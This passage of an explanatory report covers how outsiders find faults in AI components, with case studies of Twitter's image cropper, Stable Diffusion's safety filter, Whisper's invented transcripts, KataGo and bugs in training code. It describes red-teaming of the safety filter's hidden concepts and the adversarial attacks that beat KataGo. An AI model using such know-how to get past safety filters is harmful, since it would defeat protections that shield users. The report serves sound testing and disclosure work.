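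Scans of the same code can also give different results. OpenAI warns that a flaw missing from a later scan has not necessarily been fixed. If the scanner finds a particular flaw 70% of the time and scans are independent, there is a 21% chance that one scan finds it and the next misses it in unchanged code. An outsider trying to show that an update had lowered the detection rate from 70% to 50% would need roughly 90 scans with each model for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. OpenAI would also have to keep the old model available.

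### What makes faults findable

An outsider who reports a fault must be able to identify the exact version that produced it. For a model, this means the exact weight files and the versions of the software that ran them. A version number alone can be ambiguous. Microsoft's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* page is labelled "Version: 2", which could refer to the weights, the packaging or the catalogue entry. A checksum (a short code calculated from a file's contents) identifies the file itself, because it changes whenever the file does. Codex Security had 15 published versions less than three weeks after its release, so a report that mentioned only "the latest version" would leave readers unsure which one was tested. It records the model and settings for each scan, which makes the scan easier for somebody else to repeat.

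If the developer publishes its own tests, outsiders can see what has already been checked and spend their time elsewhere. They can also run the tests to confirm that the component works properly on a new machine before attributing an error to it. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard gives unreliable results if the adopter's software does not use the message format the model was trained on. Someone who runs a few test messages with known answers will notice this before reporting dozens of false alarms.

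Stating what a component is for helps people tell a fault from an unsupported use. OpenAI, for example, recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for classifying text under a policy and advises against using it as a chatbot. Without such a statement, outsiders have to infer the component's purpose, as they did with the undocumented safety filter in the image generator Stable Diffusion.

A list of known failures saves people from reporting the same thing twice. Each entry should include the settings and an input that triggers the failure. An entry like "May be less accurate in some languages" is too vague, because users can't tell whether it covers a new error in Yoruba.

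Outsiders also need to know where to report what they find. A public page works well for false alarms, since other users can add examples. Someone who discovers a way past a filter should be able to report it privately, because a public report would reach attackers before the maintainer could respond. Codex Security, for example, has a private process for reporting security problems.

Finally, outsiders need written permission to test the developer's hosted service. An open licence lets them experiment on their own copy but does not cover the service, where the same experiment might get their account closed. The permission should name the systems and methods it covers, tell testers what to do if they come across private data, and state how long they must wait before publishing. The developer should also promise not to sue testers or close their accounts if they follow these rules. The developer's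 permission does not extend to anyone else's property, so users of Codex Security may scan only code they own or have permission to assess.

### How often the basics are missing

In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) checked whether 31 published safety benchmarks were usable. The benchmarks dated from November 2022 to November 2024 and tested language models for prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) or hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). Two doctoral researchers separately followed each benchmark's instructions on a powerful server and gave up on any code that still failed after four hours. Chu, Shen and colleagues kept the better of the two results.

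Only 68% of the benchmarks ran, and 39% ran without changes. Installation instructions were flawless for 16%, had problems for 45%, and worked but left out version numbers for another 13%. These percentages appear to include four benchmarks with no public repository. Among the 27 that had one, about 78% ran and 44% ran without changes. The working scripts took about two hours on average to debug and run.

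The usual causes were mundane, such as incompatible library versions and file paths that existed only on the author's computer. Six benchmarks had problems with OpenAI's Python library, whose commands changed in version 1.0. One researcher rewrote the outdated commands, while the other added code to translate them or altered the library. Both got the benchmarks running, but no longer with the published code. Two laboratories that made different fixes in this way could report different scores under the same benchmark's name without knowing why.

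Chu and colleagues also found that only 6% of the benchmarks had ethical guidance in their repositories. One repository for the benchmark JailbreakBench contained 940 harmful answers from successful attacks in plain text, with no warning. The JailbreakBench paper discussed the ethics, but someone who downloaded the files would not necessarily read it.

The study covers only three topics and nothing released after 2024, and companies with paid engineers may do better. It is also optimistic in one respect, because a benchmark that runs can still calculate the wrong score. The results are discouraging for a developer that hopes outsiders will find such errors, because many volunteers would spend their first afternoon on installation and some would probably give up.

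### A release checklist

Most of these items take little work compared with building the component. For each item, the last column gives a sign that the developer has neglected it.

| Item | What to supply | Sign of neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | Version number, checksum, list of changes and exact library versions | Two people get different results and can't tell whether they ran the same thing |
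| Working example | A short script and its expected output | Most early messages are about installation |
| Required settings | Input format, thresholds and numerical precision | Reported faults vanish when the maintainer tries to reproduce them |
| Intended scope | Supported uses, languages and types of input | Many reports concern uses the developer never planned |
| Standard of correctness | A policy or specification with borderline examples | People argue about whether an output is wrong |
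| Developer's tests | Inputs, expected answers, scoring code and counts for each group | Nobody outside can reproduce the main result |
| Known failures | An example of each, with its conditions and any workaround | The maintainer keeps receiving the same report |
| Hazardous material | Warnings, and restricted access where necessary | Anyone can download harmful test answers without seeing a warning |
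| Reporting address | A public page for ordinary faults and a private address for security problems | The developer first learns of faults from social media |
| Permission to test | Covered systems, allowed methods and a promise not to punish testers | Researchers ask whether they are allowed to test, or publish anonymously |
| Maintainer | A named person or team with time for reports, and a date when support ends | Valid reports go unanswered for months |

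A developer can check much of this list with a trial before release. Someone who did not build the component tries to install it on a clean computer using only the files the public will get, then reproduces one published result and one known failure, and sends a practice report to the address provided. If this takes a skilled engineer more than an afternoon, the instructions need more work. If nobody at the company will have time to answer reports, the developer can look for another maintainer, as Anthropic did when it transferred its auditing tool Petri to a nonprofit.

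## Faults found in components that filter, select or act

Outsiders have found serious faults in software that crops photos, blocks images, transcribes speech and plays Go, even though the developers supplied little of what that checklist asks for. These four cases help show which tests the developers lacked and how much access outsiders needed. Because all four are successes, they can't show how often outsiders look and find nothing.

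### Twitter's image cropper

In 2018 Twitter began cropping photos automatically to make previews in its feed a consistent size. A model trained on recordings of people's eye movements gave each point in a photo a saliency score, which estimated how likely people were to look there first. The software centred the crop on the highest-scoring point. If a photo showed two people far apart, the crop could leave one of them out.

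Before launch, Twitter tested its image-cropping model for bias in four pairings: white and Black, white and Indian, white and Asian, and male and female. Each trial combined two faces in one image, in random order, and recorded which face scored higher. Twitter ran 200 trials per pairing and found no bias. It admitted in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) that it should have published this test when it launched the model, so that outsiders could repeat it.

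In September 2020, users ran their own tests by posting images that contained a lighter-skinned and a darker-skinned person to see which one the preview kept. Masters of Media's *Who gets previewed?* (2020) describes one such experiment. Users also complained that some crops showed women's bodies instead of their faces, and that nobody could choose their own crop. A few striking examples can't establish a rate, so one user ran 92 trials with photos from a research collection. In those trials the cropper favoured Black faces, the opposite of what others had reported.

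In a much larger follow-up study, *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), Twitter researchers Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra used photos of celebrities in four groups (Black women, Black men, white women and white men) and ran 10,000 random pairings for each pair of groups. According to Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), the results differed from an even split by 4 percentage points in favour of white people over Black people (54-46) and by 8 points in favour of women over men (58-42).

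Users were therefore right about race, at least for these photos. Some had also wrongly thought that the cropper favoured men. To check the complaint about women's bodies, the researchers examined 100 photos of each gender and found about three per group where the crop missed the head, usually because of something like the number on a sports shirt.

Yee and colleagues give a margin of error of one percentage point, but it applies only to their collection of photos. The collection had just 213 photos of white women, so each appeared about 47 times in every set of 10,000 pairings.

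### What 200 trials could detect

Even a perfectly fair cropper would rarely produce an exact 100-100 split in 200 trials. The standard error, which measures how much the observed share varies by chance, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035

At the usual 5% significance level, a tester reports bias only when the observed share is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. With 200 trials, the share must be above about 57% or below about 43%.

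Now suppose the true share is 54%. The observed share has to reach 56.9%, which is (0.569 − 0.54)/0.035 ≈ 0.83 standard errors above the true value. This happens by chance about 20% of the time, so the test would miss a 54-46 preference about four times in five. Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real effect the power of a test.

The same calculation works for the other differences that Twitter found in 2021.

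| Comparison | Share for the first group in 2021 | Chance that 200 trials detect it | Trials needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men and Black men | 52% | 9% | 4,900 |
| White people and Black people | 54% | 20% | 1,200 |
| White women and Black women | 57% | 51% | 400 |
| Women and men | 58% | 62% | 300 |
| White women and Black men | 63.5% | 97% | 105 |

If the same preferences existed before launch, a test of this size had about a 30% chance of missing both the race and gender differences, so it is not very surprising that Twitter found neither. The last row shows that 200 trials would have been plenty to compare white women with Black men, but the pre-launch test looked at race and gender separately.

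These figures assume that Twitter used the 5% level, which its post does not specify, and that the faces in the first test resembled the later ones. The second assumption is doubtful because the result depended on how the photos were presented. When Yee and colleagues scored each photo alone instead of joining two together, the preference for white men over Black men reversed, while the preference for women remained. They suggest, but call it speculative, that the model responds to contrast. Most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out, while the 92-trial experiment used plain white ones. If this explanation is correct, a larger test with unsuitable backgrounds would have reduced the random error in Twitter's result without correcting the error caused by the backgrounds.

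The cropping rule also made small differences in score matter more. Because the software always used the highest-scoring point, a person who scored slightly lower disappeared from the preview every time anyone posted that photo. Choosing a point at random in proportion to the scores would have avoided this, but the same photo would then have looked different from one post to the next.

### What opening the cropper added

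Twitter began testing uncropped previews in March 2021 and gave them to all users in May, at least for photos of standard shape on its mobile apps. It had concluded that "how to crop an image is a decision best made by people". Twitter had already decided to stop relying on the cropper when it published the study and its code on 19 May, which allowed outsiders to run the cropper.

In August 2021 Twitter held a bounty contest, with prizes for finding further biases or other harms in the model. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes the results. The winner used a counterfactual method, which tests how changing a face would change its score, and found that the model favoured slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned faces. The second-placed entry found that the model rarely gave the top score in group photos to people with white hair.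 It also studied how the model treated people with disabilities in such photos. Another entry found that the model favoured English over Arabic script in memes, and another found that it favoured emojis with lighter skin.

Twitter's own tests had covered only race and gender, so the findings on age, weight, disability and script were new. Some of the successful entrants had no expertise in machine learning. With the code, entrants could score any number of images without posting each one and waiting for the preview. But the bounty also offered prizes and publicity, and a patient user could have tested Arabic memes on the closed product. The results don't show how many of these faults outsiders would have found from the code alone.

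Twitter thought the model had often learned its biases from the eye-tracking data. Other companies use the same public data, so the findings could help them even though Twitter was abandoning its cropper. The findings do not seem to have led to a repaired version. When the software index Ecosyste.ms checked the public repository in August 2024, the last change was from October 2021.

Twitter removed the crop, the change that mattered to its users, after complaints about the closed product and an internal study. Opening the code showed that the problem was much broader than the complaints suggested. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Behind the scenes* (2021), the researcher Sasha Costanza-Chock called the opening a step forward but said that companies also need internal teams working on bias and harm.

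### Stable Diffusion's safety filter

Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion to the public in August 2022, with a filter that blacked out images it classed as unsafe. The developers did not document the filter, so outsiders could not know what tests it had passed. The filter also got very little exposure before launch, because the company gave researchers early access to the generator for 12 days but included the filter only for the last three.

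In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) used the public code to work out what the filter did. It converted each image into a list of numbers and compared this with 17 stored lists, each representing a forbidden concept. If the image was too close to any of them, the filter blocked it. The developers had published the numbers but not the names of the concepts, so reading the code did not reveal what the filter was meant to block.

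The researchers identified 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concerned nudity or sexual content, not violence or gore, and the filter blocked no violent images in the researchers' trials. Three further concepts, all depictions of children, made the filter stricter, but only when checking for sexual content, so violent images of children also passed.

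The filter also blocked 8 of 15 harmless images made from a request for Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit. When the researchers replaced him with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman, it blocked none.

A filter for sexual content alone is a reasonable product, and the developers may never have intended to block violence. But an app maker who saw the words "safety filter" could easily have assumed that it blocked violent images too. Someone who knew about the gap could have added a second filter. In the weighted sum used earlier to estimate failure rates, violent images are a group with a failure rate close to 100%.

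The developers told Rando and colleagues that the filter was far from perfect, and that they had hidden the concepts to avoid exposing users to explicit words. After the paper appeared, the researchers learned that another organisation's public repository already contained a plain list of concepts. It did not mention Stable Diffusion, and the developers had not pointed to it when a user asked about the hidden concepts. A few sentences of documentation would have saved the researchers most of this work. The researchers recommended that developers publish the known limits of their filters and name a contact for reports.

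### Whisper

OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition model, in September 2022. Anyone can download the weights or pay to use a hosted version. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet and tested it on standard collections of recorded speech. According to *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), it often matched systems tuned for those collections.

The usual measure in such tests is the word error rate, which adds up the wrong, missing and extra words and divides the total by the number of words spoken. An invented sentence therefore counts as just a few more errors. If a model transcribes 1,000 recordings of 14 words each and adds ten invented words to each of 14 transcripts, the word error rate rises by one percentage point, as it would if the model had misspelled 140 unimportant words. The rate is undefined for a recording in which nobody speaks,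 because the calculation would divide by zero.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) looked directly for invented text. In April and May 2023, they sent OpenAI's hosted service 13,140 short recordings, nearly 40 hours in total. The recordings came from interviews with people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Because invented text usually changed from one run to the next, they looked for recordings where the two transcripts differed and contained more words than the speaker had said, then checked these by hand.

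Researchers found 187 recordings, or 1.4%, where Whisper had invented text in at least one of two runs. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Of the 26,280 individual transcripts, 312, or about 1.2%, contained inventions. The true rate was probably higher, because the method missed any invention that was identical in both runs.

Of the 312 transcripts, 38% contained something potentially harmful, such as violence, a made-up name or illness, or an instruction to visit a website. For example, when a speaker said that someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". Whisper invented text more often in recordings with long pauses, which may explain much of the difference between the groups. On average, recordings from speakers with aphasia contained no speech for 41% of their length,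 compared with 15% for other speakers.

Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable made-up text when they ran the same 187 recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI. This is good evidence that the fault was not common to all speech recognition. But the researchers had chosen these recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison is little help in judging whether the other services might fail on different recordings.

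The hosted service improved during 2023, and in December only 12 of the 187 recordings still produced inventions. The drop is too large to be random variation, since 125 of the 187 had failed in both earlier runs. The researchers credited updates that OpenAI had made in late November. They also retested 250 recordings chosen at random and found one new invention. By the estimate used earlier for a test with one failure, the rate of new inventions could still have been as high as 1.9%, so the sample was too small to establish how reliable the service had become.

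In October 2024, Fortune (2024) carried an Associated Press (AP) investigation of Whisper based on interviews with more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers. One of them had found invented text in eight of ten transcripts of public meetings. Healthcare Brew (2024), citing the AP, reported that about 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were already using Whisper to document patient visits. The investigation is not entirely independent of Koenecke's study, because one of the two reporters, Hilke Schellmann, also co-authored the study.

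The company Nabla adapted Whisper to medical language for its transcription tool. Burke and Schellmann reported in *AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things no one said* that the tool had transcribed an estimated 7 million medical visits. Nabla knew that Whisper could invent text and said it was working on the problem, but its tool erased the original recordings for data safety. If one visit in 1,000 had gained an invented sentence, 7,000 records would contain one, and nobody could check them against the recordings.

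OpenAI replied that it took the issue seriously and was working to reduce it. It also pointed to its existing advice not to use Whisper in "high-risk domains", which Healthcare IT News quotes in *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*. Microsoft still advised caution in such domains on its *openai-whisper-large* page, updated in April 2025. These warnings are useful to a hospital that reads them, but they don't help patients whose doctors bought a finished product and may not know it contains Whisper.

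The fault persisted in a later version of Whisper, large-v3. For *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), researchers gave Whisper recordings that contained no speech. Large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of them, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (September 2026) still described the fault and warned that it can spread, because developers train other models on Whisper's transcripts. Such models don't necessarily inherit it in full. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) notes that one of them, Distil-Whisper, invents less text than the original on long recordings.

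Outsiders have also tried to repair Whisper. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) adjusted the model's internal activity while it ran. This cut the share of speech-free test recordings for which large-v3 invented text from 86.88% to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. (The starting rate is much higher than 40.3%, probably because the test sounds were different.) *Calm-Whisper* reports a reduction of more than 80% with no loss of accuracy.

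Koenecke's team needed only the hosted service to measure the fault, but repairs like Aparin's require access to the weights and help only people who install the repairs.

### KataGo

Although losing at Go harms nobody, Go programs are useful for studying components that act, because every failure ends in a clear defeat. KataGo, which David Wu developed and released in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program. It learned mainly by playing against itself. It had beaten other leading programs, including ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. Researchers then found weaknesses in KataGo that, as far as anyone knows, enthusiasts and professionals had not exploited in about three years of using it.

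Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, an adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The researchers did not let the adversary read KataGo's weights, but it could query KataGo's network for its move in any position. They trained the adversary first against early, weak versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones, which was possible because Wu had published the whole training history.

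The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. The researchers added a simple rule to prevent this, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. They trained another adversary against the corrected version. This one got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until one move before the capture.

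KataGo's loss rate depended on how many positions it examined before each move. With 4,096, which makes it much stronger than any human, the undefended program lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the adversary. With 10 million, which can take more than an hour per move, it still lost 72% of 50 games. The second figure is uncertain because the sample is small (the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 84%), but examining more positions clearly did not solve the problem. The same adversary lost to human amateurs.

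Other Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the same adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should win almost no games against such programs. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and learned the strategy without computer assistance. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving it nine free stones at the start. Other people have since beaten several more programs this way. This supports the worry that attackers can practise on an open system and use what they learn against a closed one.

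Wu began to train KataGo against the strategy in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of its practice games started from positions where the trap was already under way, and he added more positions as Go players found them. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it began to win again after the researchers trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) went on to test later versions of KataGo and defences of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

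| Version of KataGo | Defence | Positions examined per move | Losses to an adversary trained against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | A few practice games start from the trap | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | More of the same training | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Positions from newer adversaries added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Researchers' own version | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

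The rows are not directly comparable, because some adversaries had more training than others. Still, every defended version lost less often than the original, and attacking them generally took more computing power per win. The researchers' own version also beat all of its earlier opponents. But another new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program, won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, and that version could be beaten with the ring too.

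Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. To a human player they look much alike and are about equally easy to stop. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular traps without learning what they have in common. The same could happen with a safety classifier retrained on each batch of reported misses, so its maintainer should test the new version on new attempts to evade it as well as on the old reports.

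### What the internal tests had in common

Stable Diffusion's tests are unknown, but the other developers used measures that could barely detect the faults. Twitter compared results only by race and gender, so its tests could not have revealed bias by age or writing system. Whisper was measured by word error rate, which only works on audio that contains speech. In KataGo's practice games, both players had the same blind spot, so neither would exploit it. More tests of the same kind would have helped only with Twitter's race and gender results.

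Most of these faults took little testing to find once someone had the right idea. If a model invents text for 40% of recordings without speech, ten such recordings have a 99% chance of exposing the fault. A single request for a violent image would have shown the gap in Stable Diffusion's filter. The exception was KataGo's ring fault, which took an adversary more than 2,200 days of processor time to find, about 14% of the time needed to train KataGo.

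## Faults found in training and ranking code

Outsiders found the faults in Whisper and KataGo by running a finished model and observing its behavior. This works less well for faults in training code, because their only effect is a model that differs somewhat from the one the developer meant to train. Ranking code is often easier to check, because anyone who has the code can read some of its rules.

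### Why training faults are silent

Training repeats the same few steps many thousands of times. The model processes a batch of examples, and the loss function scores its errors. The software then calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect that score. A program called the optimiser uses the gradient to adjust the parameters.

Developers can use the same code to train a model to do algebra and to refuse requests for weapons. If the code skips some examples or weights them incorrectly, developers may wrongly believe that the model received its full safety training.

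Such a fault rarely stops the training. A gradient calculated from a quarter of the examples still points in roughly the right direction, so the loss falls and the model improves. The developer sees a normal loss curve and nothing that shows how much higher the final score could have been. Researchers have mainly measured how these faults affect the training itself or mathematics scores, so their effect on safety training is inferred from the shared code.

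### The gradient accumulation fault

A large batch usually gives a steadier gradient than a small one, but it may not fit into the memory of a graphics processor (GPU). Gradient accumulation splits the batch into groups, calculates a gradient for each in turn and adds the gradients together. The optimiser adjusts the model only after the last group. The result should be the same as if the whole batch had fitted into memory.

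For a language model, the loss is normally an average over tokens. If there are G groups, and group g has n_g tokens with a total loss of S_g, the correct loss is

(S₁ + S₂ + … + S_G) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_G)

Much of the open training code instead calculated the mean loss of each group and then averaged the means:

(S₁/n₁ + S₂/n₂ + … + S_G/n_G) / G

Suppose one group is a 10-token refusal with a mean loss of 3.0, and the other is a 90-token explanation with a mean loss of 1.0. The total loss is 30 + 90 = 120 over 100 tokens, so the correct mean loss per token is 1.2. The faulty formula gives (3.0 + 1.0)/2 = 2.0.

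The gradient is wrong in the same way. The refusal should have 10% of the weight in this batch but gets 50%, so each of its tokens counts nine times as much as a token in the explanation. Refusals are often shorter than helpful answers, so the fault could conceivably make a model refuse too readily, though this is a guess.

The two formulas agree whenever all groups have the same number of tokens, so a unit test with two groups of equal length would not catch the fault. This helps explain how it got into so much software. Developers training a model from scratch usually pack texts together to a fixed length, which gives every group the same number of tokens. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) explain in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that fine-tuning software inherited the faulty formula from this pretraining code. In fine-tuning, where a developer trains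 an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, prompts and answers vary in length, so the formula is wrong at almost every step.

### From the first notice to the repair

*Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), by Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, credits a user called Zhaofeng with noticing in 2021 that training with gradient accumulation gave a higher loss than training on the full batch. Another user, Benjamin Marie, noticed the same problem in early October 2024.

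Unsloth reproduced the discrepancy by keeping the batch at 16 examples and changing only how the software split it, from one group of 16 to 16 groups of one. Loss rose with the number of groups. Researchers had already seen the same discrepancy with a more precise number format, which counted against the popular explanation that it was rounding error from adding up many small numbers. When Unsloth removed the division by the number of tokens, all the loss curves matched, so the division was the cause.

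Unsloth also measured how far each run's parameters were from those of the full-batch run. The distance rose from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of groups increased. Unsloth attributed 0.0068 to unavoidable rounding and said its correction made the error more than ten times smaller. A tenfold reduction from 0.0286 would leave less than 0.0068, so these figures probably don't all come from the same comparison. They also don't show whether the model's answers got worse, which a user would want to know.

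The faulty loss can also be too low. The post's proof that it is always too high assumes that every text has the same total loss. If the refusal in the example had a mean loss of 1.0 and the explanation 3.0, the correct loss would be 2.8 and the faulty one still 2.0. Someone checking their own software should therefore look for a difference in either direction.

Unsloth published its findings on 15 October. The next day, Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) announced a correction to the company's Transformers library. The new code adds up the losses of all tokens and divides once by the number of tokens in the whole batch. Hugging Face said it had shipped a fix in less than 24 hours, and it told users to expect correct behaviour by the following day if they installed the development version. The first change covered only the most popular models, and the company planned to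 ask volunteers to help extend it to the rest.

### Is equal weight per example a legitimate choice?

A defender of the old formula could say that there is no single correct weighting. Counting every token equally lets long answers dominate training, and a developer might reasonably want each example to count the same. Hugging Face's defence was milder. It said that its loss function was only a default and that users with other needs were supposed to calculate their own.

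But the old formula gave equal weight to groups, so examples counted equally only if each group contained exactly one. People usually choose the group size according to how much memory they have. The loss is 1.2 with the refusal and the explanation in one group, and 2.0 with them in two. Two people with the same data and the same nominal batch size could therefore train different models because one of them had a larger GPU.

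A developer who wants each example to have equal weight can write that into the loss function, where others can see it and it does not depend on the hardware. Hugging Face admitted that its training program relied heavily on the default loss function, so many users had never made a choice. As part of the repair, it began work on letting users supply their own loss function.

### The DeepSpeed fault and its companion

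DeepSpeed is Microsoft's open source software for training large models on many GPUs. To save GPU memory, it can keep the optimiser in the computer's main memory and copy the gradients there. A code change in September 2024 broke this copying when users also used gradient accumulation.

The software calculated a gradient for every group and added the gradients correctly on the GPU. But the instruction to copy the gradients to main memory was in a branch of the code that ran only for the first group, so the optimiser never received those from the other groups. If a batch of 64 examples were split into eight groups, 56 examples would have no effect on the model. The fix moved the copy instruction out of the branch so that it ran after every group.

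Limozin and colleagues, mostly at ETH Zurich, found this fault while working on OpenRLHF, an open source fine-tuning package that uses DeepSpeed. OpenRLHF also had the older averaging fault, but across GPUs. Each GPU calculated the mean loss over its own tokens, and the software then gave these means equal weight, even though the GPUs had different numbers of tokens.

To isolate the two faults, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on about 46,000 worked solutions. They trained it in OpenRLHF with neither fault corrected, each corrected separately, and both corrected. They compared the results with those from verl, a separate package that does not use DeepSpeed. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests and one general test, with three training runs per row.

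| Training code | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both faults | 48.3 |
| Averaging fault corrected | 49.1 |
| DeepSpeed fault corrected | 53.4 |
| Both corrected | 54.0 |
| verl | 53.8 |

The DeepSpeed fault clearly caused most of the 5.7-point drop. The scores are much weaker evidence that the averaging fault did any harm. Correcting it added 0.8 points on its own and 0.6 after the other correction, and with only three runs per row, differences that small could be chance. The loss curves are better evidence. The DeepSpeed fault shifted the average loss, the averaging fault made the loss fluctuate more, and only the version with both corrections matched verl.

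Gradients in the faulty version were also much smaller than they should have been. A developer could have seen their size on an ordinary monitoring chart, but would have needed a second implementation to know what size was normal.

For a comparison to expose a fault, the second implementation also has to be free of it. Early versions of verl had the averaging fault too, which its maintainers corrected only in November 2025. Before then, a comparison with verl could have exposed the DeepSpeed fault but might well have missed the averaging fault.

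One quick test would have caught both faults without a second package. A programmer can train for one step on a full batch of texts of different lengths, repeat the step from the same starting parameters with the batch split into four groups, and check that the two sets of updated parameters match apart from rounding.

### Which published conclusions changed

The usual way to train a model to reason has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it then attempts problems and gets a reward for correct answers. Several recent papers proposed "mixed-policy" methods, which combine the two kinds of training, and reported that these methods beat the standard sequence.

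The researchers who developed these methods trained their new models in verl, which the DeepSpeed fault could not affect. But they often compared these models with fine-tuned models from software that had the fault, or copied such scores from earlier papers. In those comparisons, the fault lowered only the fine-tuned models' scores.

Limozin and colleagues repeated the standard sequence with corrected code. On six mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 57.0, compared with 53.2 for SRFT, the best of five mixed-policy methods. With Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, the standard sequence averaged 43.7 on five tests, compared with 21.5 for the best mixed-policy method. A version with a tenth of the usual reinforcement learning steps still scored 55.6 on Qwen and used less compute than either of the two mixed-policy methods whose compute use the researchers estimated.

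The corrections also cast doubt on a claim about Llama itself. Earlier papers had reported that Llama couldn't follow the full instructions used with Qwen, and had used a simpler version for it. After fine-tuning with the corrected code, Llama followed the full instructions without difficulty. A safety team could similarly mistakenly conclude that a model cannot learn a rule when the training code has discarded most of the examples of it.

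The software faults don't explain every overturned result. SRFT's developers had compared it with a model fine-tuned at one-tenth the learning rate used in the other papers. Better settings raised that model's average by 5.5 points and cut SRFT's advantage over fine-tuning alone from 7.6 points to 2.1. On three tests outside mathematics, SRFT kept a small lead over the standard sequence, 62.5 to 59.9. The published details of two other methods, ReLIFT and HPT, were too incomplete to confirm that the faults had affected the comparison.

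The claim that mixed-policy methods beat the standard sequence on mathematics is therefore no longer well supported, at least for these two models. A mixed-policy stage might still help after proper fine-tuning, but the researchers did not test this. They warn that the same faults could have affected research in other fields, because the software is not specific to mathematics.

### Faults in reinforcement learning code

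Outsiders can also check training code against a written description of what it should do. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes an example from TRL, Hugging Face's library for reinforcement learning. For each token, the code should have computed the ratio of the token's probability under the current model to its probability under the version that generated it. One wrong line replaced these per-token ratios with an average over the whole response. The error affected part of an estimate of how far a model has moved from a reference model. Developers often use this estimate to keep training from changing a model too much.

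The loss fell normally in the affected runs. A contributor found the mistake by comparing the code with the method described in the specification of the DeepSeek-V3 model. The comparison was possible because both were public, and it required no GPUs.

Other faults appear only when people combine programs that each work properly. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates the responses and another trains on them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, tested shortcuts meant to make the generating program faster or smaller. With a compression method called AWQ, 18.6% of tokens had a probability ratio outside the range of 0.8 to 1.2, so the trainer silently limited their effect. AWQ also made the process about 5% slower. Other shortcuts, such as reusing earlier calculations for repeated text, were exact and caused no such problem.

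*What Broke & Why* recommends measuring how much the two programs' probabilities differ and running a short held-out evaluation before adopting any shortcut that changes the output. It also lists known faults by issue number, so users can check whether their version has one before looking for a mistake in their own code.

### What studies of framework bugs count

*Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) examined 308 fixed bugs from DeepSpeed, NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and HPC-AI Tech's Colossal-AI, which all divide the work of training or running a model among many GPUs. The most common symptoms were crashes, incorrect results and failures to install or compile. The main causes were misuse of programming interfaces, wrong settings, incorrect implementation and missing input checks.

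Some faults produced incorrect results without an error message. In Colossal-AI, a data loader fed the model the same prompts repeatedly. DeepSpeed updated the learning rate after the optimiser had used it, so the optimiser kept working with the default rate. If either mistake occurred during safety training, the run could finish but leave the model poorly trained.

Once somebody had identified a bug, the repair was often small, and 48% of repairs changed no more than ten lines of code. But 20% changed more than 50 lines, and one in Colossal-AI took nearly five months and changed 1,775 lines in 37 files. About 6% of the bugs stayed open for more than a month and drew more than ten comments.

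Outside users may lack the hardware needed to reproduce a bug. One DeepSpeed error appeared only on a machine with eight high-end GPUs and 1,024 gigabytes of main memory. Another user tried to reproduce it on a smaller machine, but the program froze for an hour without showing the error. Yu and colleagues recommend that maintainers provide a way to simulate a large installation on a single computer, which would let more people investigate such reports.

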